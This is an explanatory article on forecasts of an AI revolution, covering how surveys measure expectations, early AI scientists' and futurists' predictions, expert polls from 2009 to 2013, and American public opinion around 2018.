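# Who expected an AI revolution, before and after ChatGPT

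## What it means to expect an AI revolution, and how surveys measure it

An AI revolution is a change in work and daily life, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or the internet. Researchers and writers have predicted one on and off since the 1950s. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, and public attention to AI rose sharply. The release is a natural dividing line between forecasts because people who made later ones could already try the product.

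Two common claims are that the people who predicted an AI revolution are a single recognisable group with a shared outlook, and that most people in the early 2020s expected little from AI. Dated forecasts and opinion surveys can test both claims, but only once it is clear which belief each forecast or survey answer expresses. Two people who expect an AI revolution can still disagree about how large it will be, when it will come, whether it will do good, and how sure anyone can be.

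### Size, date, desirability and confidence

People use "revolution" for changes of very different sizes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most newcomers misread this. He suspected they were thinking of the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion, which usually means something much smaller.

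In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three meanings of "transformative". AI might irreversibly change one important field, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It might spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it might alter civilisation itself, as the Industrial Revolution did. They list computers and the internet as the latest of five waves of technological change since 1770, and argue that no single wave matched the Industrial Revolution in breadth. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the internet therefore expects much less than transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

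Researchers can measure expected size without using any of these words. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what percentage of the tasks that humans are paid to do AI could feasibly complete at that moment, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. (This is a question about what machines could do. Whether daily life would change as a result is a further matter.)

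Questions about the date come in two formats. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used both in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person's "timeline" is usually the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance.

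To measure desirability, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would one day exist, then asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Although 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Describing respondents as "optimists" or "doomers" leaves out most of this information.

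The gap between the years given for a 10% chance and a 90% chance shows how confident a forecast is. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI could do half of all paid human tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 28.5 years for a 90% chance. Confidence also matters when describing what individuals predicted. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position. Someone could agree with both claims and still think it 90% likely that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036. Saying that he "predicted an AI revolution", without giving the probability, would misstate his claim.

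### Definitions, and what a lower bar does to the date

The terms "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour" recur in this literature. Grace and colleagues say HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted the machines.

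Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, but it has no settled definition and polls often leave it undefined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. The report treats AGI as a family of concepts, ranging from OpenAI's wording about "most economically valuable work" to systems that equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

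Unlike the other three, transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system that sped up science enormously but could do little else would qualify.

Forecasts depend heavily on how much AI must be able to do to meet the survey's definition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several thresholds. The median date for a 50% chance of AI systems that could collectively do 50% of paid human tasks was 10 years away; for 99% of tasks, it was 50 years away. Because the same respondents gave both answers, the 40-year gap comes from the threshold, not from disagreement between optimists and sceptics. Definitions matter in public polls too. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, from a 2018 survey of American adults, used the term for machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, which is an easier standard than "every task".

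Forecast dates can differ widely even when the milestones are nearly the same. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. The gap is odd because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one before they dated the automation of all labour. Anyone who quotes only one of the dates as "what AI researchers expect" is choosing between two conflicting forecasts without saying so.

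### Who answers

For a probability sample, the pollster picks people or addresses at random and so knows how likely each one was to be invited. An opt-in sample is made up of people who chose to take part, such as readers who click on a forum's poll or volunteers who fill in web questionnaires for rewards.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in and three probability-based samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Pew gave all six the same questionnaire in the summer of 2021 and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based samples by 2.6. Much of the difference came from what Pew calls bogus respondents. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with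 1% to 2% in the probability-based samples. Probability-based samples can also be wrong, because people invited at random can still decline. They overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples were more accurate on that question. The benchmarks covered matters of fact, such as voting and employment, but there is no official figure for beliefs about the future of AI, so an error of the same size could go unnoticed.

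The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When opinion splits evenly, the margin is roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 5,000. Pew's opt-in samples already had about 5,000 people, so adding more volunteers would hardly have reduced their average error of 5.8 points. A small margin also doesn't mean that respondents agree. Grace and colleagues had a narrower band around their average forecast in 2023 than in 2022, but they warn that this came from the larger sample and that individual researchers had not converged.

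Surveys of experts fall between the two types. The organisers usually invite everyone on a list of published authors, but the authors decide whether to reply. In 2023, 15% replied. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of 1,634 did, or about 21%. Self-selection can skew the sample, as an earlier poll by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom shows. The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the poll's 170 respondents came from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Specialists in AGI were the keenest to reply, and one might expect them to favour early dates.

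Pollsters can measure change by putting the same question to a fresh sample each time (a repeated cross-section) or to the same people (a panel study), though polling firms also call any standing pool of respondents a "panel". A repeated cross-section shows that a population's views have changed, but not whose. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used both methods in 2019. Between the fresh samples of 2016 and 2019, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 researchers who answered in both years, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that change is not statistically significant. The fresh samples are also hard to compare, because the 2019 sample answered about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, an easier standard than the "every task" of 2016. The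 easier standard should have brought the date closer. Since it didn't, researchers may have come to expect HLMI later than they had in 2016.

### How the question shapes the answer

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. The two formats for asking about dates produce a large one. In 2023, researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave it the same chance within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and weight them equally.

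Offering a list of answers also affects what people say. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 presidential election in which 58% of voters chose the economy as their deciding issue when it was on a list, while 35% named it without a list. So people who don't mention AI when a pollster asks an open-ended question about the future may still expect something from it.

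Acquiescence bias is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the statement. A poll that asked only whether people agreed that "AI will transform society" would therefore overstate how many believe it. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two opposed statements. Another remedy is to reverse the statement for a random half of the sample, as Hill and Roberts did in 2023 in experiments on conspiracy beliefs. Inattentive and fraudulent answers can still distort the results. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes one apparent finding to such answers and concludes that attention checks do not fully solve the problem.

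In GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans, 18% answered "don't know" when asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. Excluding them would have increased every other answer's share by more than a fifth. When Pew moved its polls from telephone to online, it found that results were among the most likely to jump on questions it had tracked over time where people had volunteered "don't know" by phone. A sudden rise in firm opinions about AI may therefore be partly due to the switch.

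The last type of question, the meta-question, is about other people's views. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. These answers reflect what respondents believe their peers think, and those beliefs can be wrong. Anyone who says from memory that "most people" saw nothing coming is in effect answering a meta-question about the whole public.

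### Five tests of a consistent group

People who predicted an AI revolution form a consistent group to the extent that they make the same claim, give similar dates, judge the outcome similarly, reason in similar ways and hold their view over time. They could be consistent in some of these ways but not others.

Whether people who expected an AI revolution were making the same claim depends on the threshold each had in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Statements that name the same threshold at the same stage would support the idea that these people form a group. If their forecasts no longer looked alike once each person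 defined "AGI" or "revolution", that would be evidence against it.

Similar dates show agreement only if the forecasts use the same definition and the same probability. For example, a 10% chance within 20 years can't be compared directly with the year by which someone else sees a 50% chance. It is more useful to compare the predictors' dates with those of AI researchers at large, whose individual forecasts vary very widely. The predictors look like a group if their dates cluster much more tightly than the researchers' do, but if their dates are just as scattered, they share little beyond an interest in the subject.

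Predictors agree about the outcome if they give similar probabilities to good and bad results. A group in which some expect flourishing and others expect extinction disagrees, even if every member names the same year. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremes, so a single hopeful or fearful quotation is weak evidence of what someone expects.

Shared reasoning is harder to establish, because people can reach the same date for different reasons. In 2016 Karnofsky found surveys and trend lines of little use and relied more on long conversations with a few researchers about recent progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model for the same organisation to estimate when computing power would match benchmarks such as the capacity of the human brain. Members of a real group would cite the same causes and revise their forecasts in response to the same news. But if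 they all took the argument from one source, their agreement is only about as much evidence as a single forecast.

To count as having held the view over time, a person must have expressed it in at least two dated statements, the first from before 30 November 2022. Forecasters who changed their predicted date as evidence came in still count, but people whose first recorded forecast dates from 2023, or who dropped the idea whenever progress seemed slow, do not. Repeated cross-sectional surveys can't show whether someone held the view over time because they don't follow individuals. Zhang and colleagues believed their study was the first to ask the same respondents again for a forecast of AI progress, but it matched only 49 of them. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from what particular people wrote and said in public.

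## Who predicted an AI revolution before 2018

### The first AI scientists

Several of the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s expected machines to match people within a few decades. Muehlhauser read their original texts for a 2016 review of past forecasts. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but in the same talk he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

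In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. He thought such a machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" after which machines would handle all the problems of science and nobody would need to work. That would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

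Some famous quotations from the period are weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was therefore predicting that machines could do any job, but not that they would do every job more cheaply than people, and HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it requires both. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He denied having said so, and the article has errors elsewhere, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed to have agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that it would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of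 either man saying anything like that before 1977, so it is unclear what Minsky expected in 1970.

Other scientists had doubts at the time. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky argued with John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who replied that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The best evidence of what less famous researchers thought is a 1972 poll in which the AI scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. So by 1972, only a minority even of specialists expected human-level AI as soon as Simon and Good had.

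### Expert systems in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, enthusiasm about AI was mostly about expert systems rather than a broader AI revolution. An expert system is a program that imitates the decisions of human specialists in one narrow field. One of them, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

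Some of the publicity did use the language of revolution. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by ranking a genuinely intelligent computer with the Industrial Revolution in importance, but it was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Senior researchers were uneasy about the excitement, and at a 1984 panel they warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. The phrase "AI winter" comes from that panel.

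Muehlhauser knew of only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and none had much to do with expert systems. People who promoted expert systems were promising useful commercial tools, and most of them did not predict an AI revolution.

### Futurists and AI-risk writers

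Moravec and Waltz got their dates by extending the trend in computing power until it reached their estimates of the human brain's power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a broader theory on similar trends. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his claim that technological progress follows an exponential "law of accelerating returns". He has repeatedly named 2029 as the year by which AI will match people at everything they can do. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with machines, multiplying their intelligence a billionfold, an event that he and others call the Singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised that word in a 1993 essay, in which he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

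Many futurists of the 1990s knew one another from mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the Singularity and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. One active member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

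After 2000, writers on AI risk usually gave vaguer dates than Kurzweil and paid more attention to what could go wrong. Muehlhauser (2012) set out their case, arguing that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it came, there was a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow. He added that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would do enormous good. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reported that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a more specific forecast in a 2011 interview, putting the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

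### What the dated predictions have in common

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered them by searching the literature since 1950, and 95 of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year for a 50% chance if a forecaster gave one. When someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

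The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found it in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The other dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Because the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

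That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each forecaster reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, but maintained that there were still good grounds for distrusting experts' dates, since experts disagree widely and many of their past predictions have failed.

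When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation, the groups did differ. Among AGI researchers, who work directly on building general intelligence, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. AGI researchers and futurists were therefore more likely than the others to say "about 20 years", although each group made few predictions.

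Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that recent ones probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts rejects this inference in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Suppose that in 1990 one person expected AI in 10 years and another in 40. By 2012 only the 10-year forecast has had time to fail, so any collection of known failures contains too many short forecasts. The resemblance between the failed predictions and the full set therefore can't show that recent forecasters are repeating old mistakes.

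Comparing early predictions with late ones is a better test. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Predictions made before 2000 and those made since put AI about equally far ahead. For any given number of years, the share of forecasters who expected AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all of which put AI less than 30 years away. Michie's respondents in 1972 were more cautious, with a median of 50 years, though his poll had no option between 20 and 50. Early over-optimism therefore appears in a few public statements but not in the one early poll.

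AI Impacts points out that people who kept saying "20 years" for decades could have been making reasonable forecasts. If AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, then until it arrived, there would always be about a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 20 years.

### Whose predictions the database contains

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists of the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That is 46 of 65, or about 70%. (He lists another 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75. A figure of 19 would fit.)

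Kruel interviewed a mixed group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI scientist Nils Nilsson and Legg. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI had also commissioned the search for predictions. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from a different social network, such as the machine-learning community, would have found a fairly different set of predictions.

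The database therefore records only people who published a forecast or were asked for one by an interviewer. It can't show what share of AI researchers, let alone the public, expected a revolution. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level AI, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. People who volunteer a date also tend to choose an earlier one than people who are surveyed, so published predictions make early dates look more common than they were. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was on the order of a decade.

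### Do people predict AI just before their own death?

Some critics have suspected forecasters of wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She compared the dates they predicted with the years they would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) turned this into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict exciting technologies for a time when they will still be alive to enjoy them. Many readers take this to mean just before the forecaster's death.

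Kelly's own evidence was weak. Maes had not kept her data. Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity himself and found that half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, but only assuming they would live to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, the correlation would be strong, because a 60-year-old would expect AI decades sooner than a 30-year-old would. It was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts suggests in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which could save the forecaster's life in a way that human-level AI by itself would not. The law looks false for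 human-level AI, though nobody can check Maes's original finding without her data.

### Expert polls, 2009 to 2013

Polls remove one source of bias because respondents do not have to volunteer a forecast in public, but respondents are still self-selected. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed specialists at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build AGI. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled a conference on machine intelligence organised by the pair's own institute in Oxford. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reviewed these polls and added four new ones. The table gives the median answers. Some dates for the two older polls come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015).

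| Group | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, polled 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for AI, 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
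| 100 most cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The milestones differ. The AGI-09 dates are for an AI that passes the Turing test by passing for human in conversation. The 2011 poll was about "human-level machine intelligence". Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the one Grace and colleagues set.

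Even so, the 50% dates are close together, from 2040 to 2050, probably partly because of who took part. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the people at that conference as expert but probably highly selected for optimism. Müller and Bostrom report an overall median of 2040 for their four groups, but AGI conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These didn't suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure.

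In a 2006 poll at Dartmouth College, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding conference, 41% of 123 answers put the simulation of every aspect of human intelligence more than 50 years away, and another 41% said it would never happen. The results were much more skeptical than those of later polls, probably partly because this poll asked about a more demanding milestone and its audience was not mainly AGI enthusiasts.

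The gap between AGI specialists and other AI researchers appears in the public predictions too. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates, for predictions made since 2000, of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap was wider in Kruel's interviews, with medians of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have known something their colleagues didn't, or people who already thought AGI was near may have been more likely to choose to work on it. These data can't distinguish between the two explanations. None of these polls covered people who published at the main machine-learning conferences, a group first surveyed on a large scale in 2016.

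### The five tests up to 2018

People who predicted human-level AI before 2018 often meant different things by it. Even Kruel's interviewees, who answered much the same questions, had different milestones in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) contrasts two of them. The AGI researcher Pei Wang meant an AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, regardless of its abilities. Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

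In public predictions, AGI researchers and futurists agreed more closely on dates than AI researchers in general did. Of AGI researchers' predictions, 8% were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for other AI researchers. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, however, the dates to which respondents gave a 50% probability varied more in the AGI group than among the most cited authors, with standard deviations of 144 and 110 years. A few extremely late answers can inflate a standard deviation, but these figures don't suggest that the AGI group agreed on a date.

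People disagreed about whether the outcome would be good. On average, the AGI group gave a 28% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and 24% to an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave 20% and 8%, so the people who expected AI soonest were also more worried about it. Opinion was already divided in 1972, when Michie asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. The disagreement also affected what people wanted governments to do. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes him as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with the machines.

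People who expected an AI revolution reasoned more like others of their own period than like those of other periods. Some AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Moravec, Waltz and Kurzweil relied on trends in computing power. The organisers of the 2011 Oxford poll said that people who tend to answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model", in remarks reproduced in the forum post *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*. Their technical expectations still differed from those of leading AI researchers. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, 46% of the AGI group thought that simulating a whole human brain would be among the main contributors to HLMI, compared with none of the most cited authors.

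Few people can be shown to have held the view for decades. Kurzweil kept to his forecast of 2029, and Good continued to expect an ultraintelligent machine through the 1960s but moved the date back. Many of the field's early optimists became more cautious, and McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had proved harder than they had thought. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. When forecasts became common again in the 1990s, they came largely from futurists outside the field's mainstream. The cleaned database is little help in tracking individuals because AI Impacts removed repeat predictions that a person had made within ten years.

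## What the public expected, 2018 to 2022

The expert polls of 2009 to 2013 covered only specialists and conference-goers. From about 2017, pollsters asked ordinary adults similar questions, most often in the United States. Some asked when machines would match people, some asked how much AI would change work or daily life, and others asked whether people welcomed it.

### When machines would match people

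The most detailed forecasts come from a survey of American adults that GovAI, an AI policy research centre then at the University of Oxford, ran from 6 to 14 June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the results. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people from its web panel of volunteers, then kept 2,000 who matched a sample of the national population on gender, age, race and education. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov also weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. These steps make the sample resemble the country on those traits, but they can't correct for volunteers being keener on technology than other people of the same age and education.

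Respondents were told that HLMI exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". These tasks included answering subtle common-sense questions like those travel agents get, but not work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Respondents' median estimates of the chance that such machines would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The table shows the spread of answers for 2028 and 2038.

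| Chance that HLMI will exist | By 2028 | By 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 5–20% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| 20–40% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| 40–60% | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| 60–80% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| 80–95% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| More than 95% | 7.4% | 17.9% |
| Don't know, or skipped | 13.0% | 14.3% |

Americans disagreed widely about whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2028. About 39% put the chance at 60% or more, and 27% put it below 40%. They agreed more about 2038, and only about one in ten put the chance of HLMI by then below 40%.

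The much-quoted figure of 54% is that precise because Zhang and Dafoe replaced every "don't know" with the average answer, which was 54%. When all 2,000 respondents are ranked by forecast, the middle one is someone who answered "don't know". Among people who gave a forecast, the middle one chose the 40–60% band, so "about even odds" is a fairer description than "54%".

People may also choose even odds when they have no firm view. Respondents to the same survey also judged how likely each of 15 global disasters was to happen within ten years. Their average answers implied that about eight would happen, each significantly harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that respondents may have gravitated towards the middle option, 40–60%, and warn against taking those probabilities literally. The same caution applies to the HLMI forecasts, although respondents didn't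 simply choose the middle option there. Their most common answer rose from 60–80% for 2028 to 80–95% for 2038.

GovAI combined the public's answers using the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers, and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026. The researchers' 2016 forecast had reached 50% in 2061. Part of that gap must come from the definitions, since the researchers were forecasting machines that could beat humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the difference in definitions matters much. They report similar results from a 2017 pilot that they say used the researchers' definition, in which the median American gave a 44% chance by 2027. But the definition they print for the pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is closer to their own standard than to the researchers'. The public probably did expect HLMI sooner than researchers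 did, but it is unclear how much sooner.

The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious. Their median answer was 50% for 2028, close to everyone else's, and 73% for 2068, compared with 88% among people without such a degree.

Toby Walsh had already found that non-experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than experts did. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation in early 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The readers' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2039, compared with 2061 for the AI researchers and 2065 for the roboticists. For a 90% chance, the readers' median was 2060, and the medians for both groups of experts were after 2100.

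The readers were a much narrower group than the "public" Walsh calls them in his charts and discussion. They had opened an article about a computer program that beat top poker players, read to the end and accepted an invitation to take a survey. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 85% of The Conversation's readers had a degree, 40% reported an income of at least $100,000, and more than a third lived in Australia. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that most of the survey respondents were not AI experts, but according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, he apparently did not collect data on their expertise.

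The article could also have influenced the answers. It introduced a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation. Walsh then asked readers to classify the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand. The readers' median was 37 occupations at risk, the same number as in the original study, while the AI researchers' median was 33. The match may be a coincidence, but the readers were not a neutral sample, because they had just read about a machine's victory and a forecast of mass automation.

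The GovAI sample expected HLMI sooner than Walsh's respondents, who were readers of an article about AI. The median GovAI respondent gave a 70% chance of HLMI by 2038, compared with nearly 50% among Walsh's readers. The definitions differ slightly, but the comparison doesn't suggest that only people who read about AI expected HLMI early.

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2018 online poll in which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. A bare majority thought this at least somewhat likely, with 19% saying very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Another 23% said not very likely, and 25% weren't sure.

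### Jobs and daily life

Larger majorities expected change when pollsters asked about it in general terms. In September and October 2017, Gallup surveyed 3,297 American adults by mail, which can reach people who would never join a web panel. It defined AI as computers, robots or other technology that can do what humans do and also learn to do things that humans may not be able to. Northeastern University co-sponsored the survey, and its *Higher education must change to prepare Americans for artificial intelligence revolution* reports that 76% agreed AI would fundamentally change how people work and live over the next ten years. This expectation was about as common among blue-collar workers (77%) as among white-collar workers (80%).

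Campus Technology's *In an AI World, Retraining Will Come from Employers, Not Higher Ed* (2018) reports that 73% of the same respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created and 14% thought the opposite, but only 23% were afraid of losing their own job to it. Someone could sincerely hold both views, since a net loss of jobs needn't affect most workers. But the answers suggest that few people were imagining machines that could soon do nearly everyone's work.

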